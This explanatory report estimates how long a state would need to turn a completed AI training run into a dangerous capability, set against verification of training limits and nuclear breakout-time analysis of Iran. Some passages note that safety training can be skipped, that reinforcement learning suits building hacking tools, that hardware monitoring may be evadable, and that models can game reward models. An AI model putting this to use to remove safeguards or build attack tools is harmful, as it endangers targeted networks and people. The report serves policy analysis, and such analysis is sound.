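# Time from a completed AI training run to usable dangerous capability

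## What is a completed training run, and why does the time after it matter?

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and the result is a file of numbers. Turning that file into something that can do serious harm, such as breaking into the computers of a power grid, takes further work. How long this work takes matters for proposed international agreements in which states would limit the size of anyone's training runs. If one state secretly breaks the limit, the others have to find out and act before the new model becomes dangerous. How long they have depends on how much work remains after the run, and on how much of it a state in a hurry could skip or prepare beforehand.

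### From random numbers to a working assistant

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. A model is essentially one very large calculation that uses the weights to turn input text into a prediction. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

Suppose a small web shop's checkout page adds the shipping fee twice whenever a customer corrects the delivery address, and the owner wants an AI model to fix it. The model has to go through several stages before it can do this.

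In *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage, the model predicts each next fragment of a very large amount of text, including a lot of program code, from the fragments before it. The training software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions better. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned many things, including what checkout code usually looks like and what tends to go wrong in it. But it still only continues text. Given the shop owner's question, it may produce an answer or three more questions of the same sort, since web forums contain both.

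*Post-training* turns this into an assistant. Developers train the same weights further on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program or a person scores the attempts. The training software then strengthens whatever led to high scores. For the shop, the score could be whether the repaired checkout passes its tests. One part of post-training, *safety training*, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so that it will fix the shipping fee but decline to make the checkout page send card numbers to a stranger. Both tasks require much the same knowledge, most of which was in the weights before safety training began.

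*Inference* is running the model. When the owner types the question, chips use the weights to compute an answer. *Scaffolding* is ordinary software around the model that lets it open the shop's files, run the checkout, read the error message and try again, perhaps fifty times, until the fee is right. Neither inference nor scaffolding changes the weights. A developer can write scaffolding and test it on an older model while the new one is still in pretraining.

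In this report, a *completed training run* is one whose pretraining has ended, so that a full set of weights exists. This cutoff is a convention and is slightly blurry. Training software saves copies of the weights along the way in case a machine fails, and a copy from the final week will be nearly as good as the last one. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also take a great deal of computing. Still, the end of pretraining is roughly when the product of months of work first exists as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

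### What an agreement would limit

An agreement on training would forbid runs above some size, usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a version for the United States and China in which a run above an agreed amount of computation is a breach unless its owner declares it in advance and lets the other side monitor it. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers this as a deliberately demanding test case, not a draft treaty. Stricter proposals would ban the largest runs outright. Rules could also depend on what a model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of compulsory tests of how much a model eases access to weapons of mass destruction, with wide deployment depending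 on the results.

Oversight usually targets training because it is hard to hide. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and Daley observes that it can generate evidence before the model is complete. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to training on this scale, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, partly so that inspectors can leave smaller projects alone. Once the run ends, the chips move to other work and the finished model is stored as a file.

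Even during a training run, outsiders can mostly see only the building. The same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, so inspectors need some record of what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues list six ways to get one. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. It is therefore uncertain how early a secret run would be discovered.

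Computing is also an imperfect measure of danger, for two reasons that Daley gives. Better algorithms may let a training run stay under the threshold and still produce the kind of model the threshold is meant to prevent. A finished model can also gain new abilities without another training run if its owner uses more computing for inference, which lets it reason for longer.

### When is a warning timely?

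Three lengths of time decide whether a discovery helps:

- *Time to use*, U, runs from the completed training run to the first point at which a given dangerous use is possible.
- *Detection delay*, D, runs from the completed run to the moment other states learn of it. It is negative if they learn earlier.
- *Response time*, R, is what those states need, once they know, to agree on a finding and act on it.

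A warning is timely only if D + R < U. Nuclear inspectors reason similarly about "breakout time", which in the debate over Iran means the time the country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

In an example with invented numbers, a state finishes a prohibited run on 1 March and needs 60 days to turn the weights into a tool for serious cyberattacks. Other states find out on 21 March and take 30 days to check the evidence, agree on what it means and act. They act on 20 April, ten days before the tool is ready. If the state hurries by dropping safety training, cutting testing short and preparing its scaffolding in advance, it needs only 25 days. The tool is then ready on 26 March, before the other states act.

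| Case (all numbers invented, in days) | D | R | D + R | U | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery 20 days after completion, ordinary pace | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | Timely, 10 days to spare |
| Same discovery, state in a hurry | 20 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 25 days late |
| Discovery on the day of completion, state in a hurry | 0 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 5 days late |
| Discovery 10 days before completion, state in a hurry | −10 | 30 | 20 | 25 | Timely, 5 days to spare |
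| Discovery 40 days before completion, state in a hurry | −40 | 30 | −10 | 25 | Timely, and would be for any U |

In the third case, the other states learn of the run the moment it ends but still respond too late. Whenever R is longer than U, they cannot respond in time to a run they discover after completion, however good the inspectors are. In the last case, the other states have more notice than they need to respond, so U does not matter.

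U depends on how the model will be used. The same weights might be ready for cyberattacks within days but useless for years to someone who also needs a factory, so the same discovery can come too late for one danger and in time for another. Other states will not know their rival's U because it depends on preparations they cannot see, so a cautious government would have to plan for the shortest plausible value.

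R depends largely on politics. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were governments' judgments about how much doubt they could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. Governments that receive ambiguous evidence about a training run would face the same kind of quarrel, with limited time to resolve it. In Daley's test case, the parties therefore agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one, which should shorten R.

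Passing the test means that a response would arrive in time, but it still might not work.

### The case against late detection

A regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained the model and copied it, Daley wrote in August 2026, "provides information, not a warning." Spelled out as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them.
2. A state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.
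3. U is shorter than R.
4. So detection after completion is nearly worthless.

This is a stronger claim than Daley's. Daley argues that copying is hard to reverse, and that an agreement should therefore include monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspect, and graduated penalties, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access. Daley doesn't argue that deletion is unprovable or estimate U or R, so the second and third premises need their own evidence.

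The third premise is about timing. If U is shorter than R, then D + R is greater than U even when D is zero, so no discovery after completion passes the test. The first two premises answer the objection that late discovery is better than none. Discovering a hidden stockpile late can still be very useful if other states can find it and take it away. But if copies of the weights may sit on drives that nobody will ever find, other states cannot restore the position they were in before the run.

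The first premise is hard to dispute, since weights are files. The others are more open to dispute. The second may be true but matter less than it seems to, because governments often settle for less than proof. The third combines many claims, one for each dangerous use and each kind of response, and probably some are true and others false. The premises also don't fully establish the conclusion. Weights can't be used without chips to run them on, so a response could target the chips instead of the hidden copies. Information also has some value even when it comes too late to prevent the first use, because a government that knows about a rival's new model can at least start to harden its own networks.

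How closely an agreement must monitor training depends partly on whether detecting a run after it finishes is still useful. To catch a run in progress, a monitor may want to know how many chips a state has, how they connect, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. Daley warns that the same data could show a rival how fast the state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. States that fear this will restrict access, which creates more doubt and leads to demands for still more access. If late detection is nearly worthless, an agreement has to accept these risks in full, but if it retains some value, the parties could perhaps accept looser monitoring and rely more on what they can do after the run ends.

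### What the United States and China have agreed

By the end of November 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced any limit on training. Their announcements mostly concerned talks. During President Trump's visit to China in May, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

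A summit in Washington followed in the same month. Afterwards both sides said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement. The channel's purpose is also unclear, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet. Such a channel might shorten R a little, since officials would already know whom to contact. It would do little for D, because a state that has hidden a training run is unlikely to report it.

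The US and Chinese governments also disagree about where their dialogue should lead. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

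The US and China made slight progress toward AI guardrails in their November talks. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would govern how AI is used and would not restrict training runs of any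 size. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting was the leaders' third of the year and that they expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and the tariff truce still unsettled.

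## How do nuclear inspectors reason about the time from material to weapon?

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a version of this timing problem since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, checks that states do not use uranium or plutonium from civilian sites to make bombs. How often it visits a site depends largely on how fast a well-prepared state could turn the material there into bomb parts.

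### Quantities and deadlines

The agency starts with a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. *Enrichment*, usually in centrifuges, raises that share, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

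*Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and has built and tested every part of the bomb except the nuclear core. The estimates exclude the time needed for moving the material and assembling the bomb.

A *timeliness goal* is the longest the agency wants a diversion to go unnoticed. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives these figures:

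| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (for example, in 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
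| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times. Under the goals, inspectors check a store of highly enriched uranium monthly, spent fuel quarterly, and fresh power-station fuel yearly. The agency can visit less often once it has concluded that a state is hiding no nuclear material or activities. Inspectors check samples, so even an on-time visit may miss something. They plan for a 90% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity at the "high" level of assurance and a 20% chance at the "low" level.

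In every row of the table, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. Suppose inspectors count a store of highly enriched metal on 1 March and the state removes 25 kg the next day. The state could have the finished parts by 12 March, but the next count is not due until 1 April. In the previous section's terms, D alone can exceed U, even before any response begins.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the one-month detection goal puzzling. Cochran checked the estimate of 7–10 days for making weapon parts against the Hiroshima bomb, and calculated that Los Alamos made the last of its uranium parts in nine days or less. Detection within a month would therefore be too slow to catch a well-prepared state before it has its parts. A month also leaves too little time for diplomacy, since the agency's staff could hardly write a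 report and get it through the IAEA's board to the UN Security Council. Cochran also thought the significant quantities were about eight times too high for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and noted that tight budgets and reluctant governments kept inspections below the goals.

So the IAEA's system fails the test D + R < U for the most dangerous materials, at least against the best-prepared state. Governments have kept it anyway. Most states have not rehearsed every step, so their own U is longer. Safeguards are also formally intended to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", as Cochran quotes the objective, and a good chance of exposure may deter a state even if it would come a little late.

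### Making the material

To build a nuclear bomb, a state has to produce enough weapons-grade material and turn it into a device that explodes. The second task is called *weaponization*. Breakout time, the figure that dominated the debate over Iran, measures only the time needed to produce the material.

Shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. A bomb takes about 27 kg of uranium enriched to more than 90%. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each performing at most one unit a year, so it would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months. Starting from its stock of uranium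 already enriched to 3.5%, it would have needed only three months.

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* put the time at under two months for about the same number of centrifuges. Part of the gap probably comes from how much uranium each estimate assumes a bomb needs. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), a later estimate from the same organisation, assumes that 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium is enough.

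The US government wanted the deal to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for one bomb. Heinonen treated the year as the sum of detection time and action time, much like D + R. If Iran broke the deal openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to hide the breach, inspectors would depend on laboratory analysis of particles swabbed from its plants. The first results would take at least two months and a second round another month, which would leave other states three or four months to act. A secret plant could take even longer to find.

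The deal kept Iran about a year away from one bomb's worth of enriched uranium by limiting both its centrifuges and its uranium stock. Lincy and Milhollin list limits that include 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at the main plant at Natanz, enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stock of 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. At Heinonen's rate of one unit a year per centrifuge, 5,060 centrifuges would take about a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and the Steps to Building Nuclear Weapons* also puts the deal's margin at 12 months.

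That margin shrank after the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. Reaching 60% takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. By Lincy and Milhollin's figures, producing one bomb's worth takes about 4,000 units of work from natural uranium, but 96 from uranium at 60%. In May 2025 Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow could together perform about 130 units a day. At that rate, the 480 units needed to turn uranium at 60% into five bombs' worth would take roughly four days, though this is a theoretical minimum that assumes every centrifuge runs continuously.

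In *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, Albright (2024) estimated that Iran would need "about a week" to enrich enough uranium for its first bomb. David Albright works at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington that follows Iran's programme closely. This breakout time had fallen from a year, mostly because Iran had already done much of the enrichment, largely in plants that inspectors were visiting.

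### Turning material into a weapon

Enriched uranium leaves the centrifuges as a compound, uranium hexafluoride. Engineers have to convert it to metal, cast it and machine it into a core. They also need precisely shaped high explosives around the core, a firing system that sets them off together, and a neutron initiator that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. They may then test a complete device with a harmless metal in place of the uranium. Finally, they have to fit the weapon to an aircraft or missile, or at least load it onto a truck.

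Much of this work can go on before the enriched uranium is ready. Lincy and Milhollin write that a state could make the non-nuclear parts at laboratory scale, which would make the work hard to detect, and Albright expects Iran would use existing military buildings or underground sites. Outsiders may see little of such a programme. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Allied bombing stopped it in January 1991, but according to Albright the United States and its allies didn't know they had stopped it. Heinonen notes that South Africa built nuclear weapons and then destroyed its programme before the IAEA saw it.

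Policy therefore concentrates on the material. Every nuclear bomb needs it, and making it takes either a reactor and a chemical plant or a hall full of centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh the material, and they can swab enrichment plants for the particles these tend to shed. But better centrifuges are weakening this approach. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 of Iran's newer machines would fit into an area twice the size of a hockey rink and could make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium in two and a half to four months, depending on the model.

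Estimates of how long weaponization would take Iran range from weeks to years, largely because they assume different starting points and different weapons. Zhang's *Lessons from China* estimates three to five weeks, based on how quickly China assembled its first bomb in the 1960s once it had the uranium. Zhang's publisher contrasted this with experts quoted in The New York Times, who expected Iran to need up to another year for a weapon that a missile could carry. Albright's *Going for the Bomb* distinguishes a crash programme for one crude device from a full production complex for missile warheads.

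| Estimate | Product | Clock starts | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang | First bomb | Weapons-grade uranium in hand, all other parts ready | 3–5 weeks |
| Experts in The New York Times | Weapon for a missile | Weapons-grade uranium in hand | Up to 1 year |
| Albright, crash programme | Crude device, too bulky for a missile | Decision to build | 6 months or less |
| Albright, full programme | Several missile warheads a year | Decision to build | 2 years |

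Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article*, accepted that China had moved that fast but thought the comparison misleading, because China had extensive Russian help and could work undisturbed. Zhang's estimate of three to five weeks also assumes that Iran has already made every part except the uranium core. They wrote that no serious student of the Iranian programme believes this. They thought that even if Iran had worked in secret for four months beforehand, it would need at least twice as long as Zhang estimated once it had the uranium.

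The quarrel was partly over the term "threshold state", which some arms-control specialists apply to Iran, meaning roughly that it could build a bomb but has not chosen to. Albright and Burkhard objected that a country that had finished every part except the uranium would already have a nuclear weapons programme, in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If finishing the non-nuclear parts counts as a violation, other states can act months before any uranium is moved. If they have no case until the uranium is diverted, most of the warning time will have passed.

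The evidence doesn't settle which label fits. Lincy and Milhollin write that the IAEA found that Iran ran a coordinated weapons programme until 2003. They also write that there is ample public evidence that Iran tried to perfect the other parts of a weapon, but no conclusive evidence that it succeeded. In mid-2024 the US intelligence agencies stopped saying that Iran was not doing the key work.

Albright and Burkhard are probably right that three to five weeks was too short for Iran as it stood. But Zhang's assumption is close to the one behind the IAEA's conversion times, that the state has already built and tested every other part of the weapon. The IAEA plans for this possibility because it cannot rule it out, even though it doesn't think every country it inspects has done this.

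The order of the steps matters as much as their length. In Albright's crash programme, Iran spends the first four months on weaponization and diverts its safeguarded uranium only in the fifth. Inspectors are likely to notice the diversion, perhaps after a few weeks of excuses about a fire or an accident. A six-month project therefore gives other states less than two months' warning. In 2024 Albright saw this as very little time for the world to react. A year later, Albright and Burkhard judged the time after diversion "more than sufficient" for a devastating Israeli military response. Both judgments can be true because R is much shorter for an air strike that a government has already prepared than for a diplomatic campaign.

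### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. When the attacks started, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In the Jerusalem Post's *Iran could have 4 'crude' nukes in 3 months*, Albright cites an IAEA figure of 41.7 kg at that level for a significant quantity, which is roughly enough for one bomb. The stock would therefore be enough for about ten.

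The June 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's means of enriching its uranium further. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that Albright's institute concluded that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action, with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at the plants concerned. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

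Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all the uranium is. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. An agreement reached in Cairo that September set out procedures for their return, but Iran declared it void in November. In early 2026 the agency saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, in commercial satellite images. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the complex. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In March the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that "more than half" of the highly enriched stock was at Isfahan, according to PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute. But in June the IAEA told its board that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

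Little had changed by November. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran said it could not discuss renewed monitoring while under threat of attack. Since June 2025, inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power station. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, so by then it had missed about 17 in a row. The IAEA was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let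 inspections resume* (2026).

How long the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb depends on whether Iran needs to enrich its uranium stock further. In the Jerusalem Post, Albright argues that uranium at 60% is good enough for a fairly compact bomb and that adapting Iran's designs to it would be straightforward. Lincy and Milhollin think 60% could work in a simpler, heavier weapon like the one used on Hiroshima. If either view is right, the lost centrifuges matter less than the missing uranium. The strikes destroyed large, fixed machinery fairly reliably, but they left the uranium, which is smaller and movable, unaccounted for, and inspectors lost the access they would need to find it.

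### How far the comparison with AI goes

Uranium and weights play similar parts in the two stories. Both are the product of a long industrial process, and both need further work before they are dangerous. The other terms line up roughly like this:

| Nuclear term | Nearest AI term | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Well during production, but finished weights still need chips |
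| Enrichment | Pretraining | Well: both are long and need a large plant |
| Weapons-grade material | Weights | Badly, because weights can be copied |
| Significant quantity | Limit on training computation, in FLOP | Partly: better algorithms can make a fixed limit obsolete |
| Breakout time | Time from the permitted position to a completed run | Well |
| Weaponization | Post-training and scaffolding | Well in that a state can prepare in advance and out of sight |
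| Delivery | Inference, with access to a target | Loosely, since it depends on the use |
| Timeliness goal | Upper limit on D | Well |

Breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb, so it corresponds to the training run rather than to U, which begins once the weights exist. The nuclear counterpart of U is the time needed to turn that material into a weapon. The 2015 deal sought a breakout time of one year, all of which would pass before Iran had enough material for a bomb. The same approach applied to AI would count the months of a prohibited training run as warning time, provided that somebody noticed the run while it was going on.

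As in the nuclear case, a state could also do some of the work early. It could prepare scaffolding and post-training data during a secret training run, just as a weapons program can finish the explosives before touching the uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% left less than a tenth of the enrichment work to do. Similarly, a state with a permitted model just under an agreed threshold might resume training from there instead of starting again. The parties to an agreement would then have much less warning than the length of a full training run suggests.

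The comparison with nuclear material fails where copying is concerned, because model weights can be duplicated and uranium cannot. A kilogram of uranium in one bomb cannot be in another, and a bomb that explodes uses up its material, so Iran's 440.9 kg limits how many bombs it can make without producing more. These physical limits make the IAEA's bookkeeping possible. If a store should hold 100 kg and holds 75, inspectors know that 25 kg is missing and roughly what someone could do with it. A person who copies weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector who counts files finds nothing missing. Each copy is complete, costs almost nothing to make and does not wear out with use. Seizing nine of ten drives with the same weights therefore removes very little of the danger, whereas seizing nine-tenths of a uranium stock removes most of it.

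Inspectors cannot measure nuclear material exactly. In plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, measurement errors are about 0.5–1% of the plutonium processed, according to Cochran. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, would process 800 kg of plutonium and could be wrong by 4–8 kg, up to a full significant quantity. A commercial plant ten times larger could lose the same amount in about a month without anyone noticing. Inspectors can estimate this error and try to reduce it, but no such estimate exists for secret copies of a file.

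However, every copy of the weights needs chips to run, whereas a finished bomb no longer needs centrifuges and would be unaffected by their destruction. Chips are physical objects that factories make in limited numbers, so in this respect they are more like uranium than the weights are, and an inspector could in principle count them. But a state that loses one data centre may be able to run its weights in another.

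## What work turns pretrained weights into a capable system?

Developers turn pretrained weights into a capable system with software, extra computing and further training. In the cases with published figures, the further training took days or weeks. In early 2025 it could take as little as a few per cent of the chip time used for pretraining, but reinforcement learning has since raised that share.

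### Learning to answer

The first step, *instruction tuning*, trains the model on examples that each pair a request with a good answer. The main work is producing these examples. A rough industry norm is that a million prompts are enough for excellent results, according to *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training. People don't have to write all of the examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only 5,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour) to create such data for its reasoning model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A state could generate the data with an older model before the new model's weights exist.

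*Preference training* teaches the model which of two answers people prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the preferred answer, and then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers to train its reward model. Its earlier model V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. For safety training, it built another reward model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

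Preference training mostly improves a model's manner. R1's last training stage, which included preference rewards, raised its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. With too much preference training, a model can learn to raise its reward scores without giving better answers, so DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. A state that wants a hacking tool and doesn't care whether it is pleasant to use could skip most of this work and all of the safety training.

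### Practising on tasks that a program can mark

If a program can check the answer to a problem, nobody has to show the model how to solve it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, in this way, starting directly from pretrained weights. Each step of the reinforcement learning went as follows:

1. The training software picked 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each.
2. A program marked every answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests.
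3. The software compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question, using the formula *A* = (score − mean score) / standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. Good practice questions are therefore ones the model finds hard but sometimes gets right.

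R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew much longer, as it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek thinks the key ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to mark the answers, and enough computing power.

Grading the model's answers is often the hard part of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. As a result, R1 did not do much better than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for V3.

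By 2026 companies with enough ordinary computers had largely overcome this problem. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer 2 on programming tasks inside isolated virtual machines. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 a second. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company automatically produced practice tasks for the next version. An agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model rebuilds it, and the program's existing tests check the result.

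A similar approach should work for hacking, since a program can check whether an intruder has broken into a test network. It suits much of biology less well, because checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment.

### Tools, scaffolding and extra computing

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a web search or a command, in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text. Models can learn this with fairly little compute. In *Glasseek* (2026), researchers taught a model with 9 billion weights to carry out long web searches. Fine-tuning took 15 hours on 16 chips and reinforcement learning took another 48 hours on 32, under three days in total.

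Costs have also fallen quickly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a research agent for about $1,700, while a comparable earlier agent cost more than $30,000. With better-designed marking, the new agent matched the earlier one in 140 steps instead of 1,900.

These models are small. Reinforcement learning on very large models needs many more chips just to begin. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), it required 512 of Huawei's Ascend chips for DeepSeek-V3.2, and each step took about 50 minutes. At that pace, 1,000 steps would take about five weeks.

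Building scaffolding mainly takes programmers. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) tested added software that guides a coding agent with stored procedures while it works. On four tasks that took the agent more than eight hours on average, the share of checks it passed rose from 29.9% to 37.1%, and it used 32% less text. This modest gain required no retraining. Cursor combines scaffolding with training by training its model inside the same software that customers use, an approach that requires a developer to build the scaffolding first.

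Developers can also use extra computing at inference to attempt the same problem several times. When DeepSeek sampled 16 answers from R1-Zero to each AIME problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This is possible as soon as the weights exist, provided the owner has the chips. Developers now also train models to vary how long they reason before answering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three such modes.

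### How long DeepSeek's steps took

DeepSeek has published unusually complete figures for V3, which has 671 billion weights, and for the reasoning models it built on the same pretrained weights. The V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. The times in the table are chip-hours divided by the number of chips.

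| Stage | Chip-hours | Share of pretraining | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | 100% | 54 days on 2,048 chips |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | 4.5% | 2.4 days on 2,048 chips |
| V3: ordinary post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | 2.4 hours on 2,048 chips |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.8% | 8 days on 512 chips |
| R1: creating data | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 hours, if on 512 chips |
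| R1: all further training | 41,000 | 1.5% | 3.3 days on 512 chips |

The three stages behind R1 used a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the chip-hours used in pretraining. They would take 12 days on 512 chips. On the 2,048 chips that trained V3, they would take three days if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

A state in a hurry might stop eight days in, with R1-Zero, which has nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics. But R1-Zero follows precise instructions much less well, scoring 46.6 on a standard test against R1's 83.3, and is weaker at competitive programming, with a rating of 1,444 against 2,029. The last four days are therefore worthwhile for anyone who wants a dependable tool.

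These figures leave out much of the work. The total for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs, and DeepSeek tried out R1's training on a smaller model first. V3's post-training took only 2.4 hours partly because V3 learned from the outputs of an R1-series model that DeepSeek had already trained.

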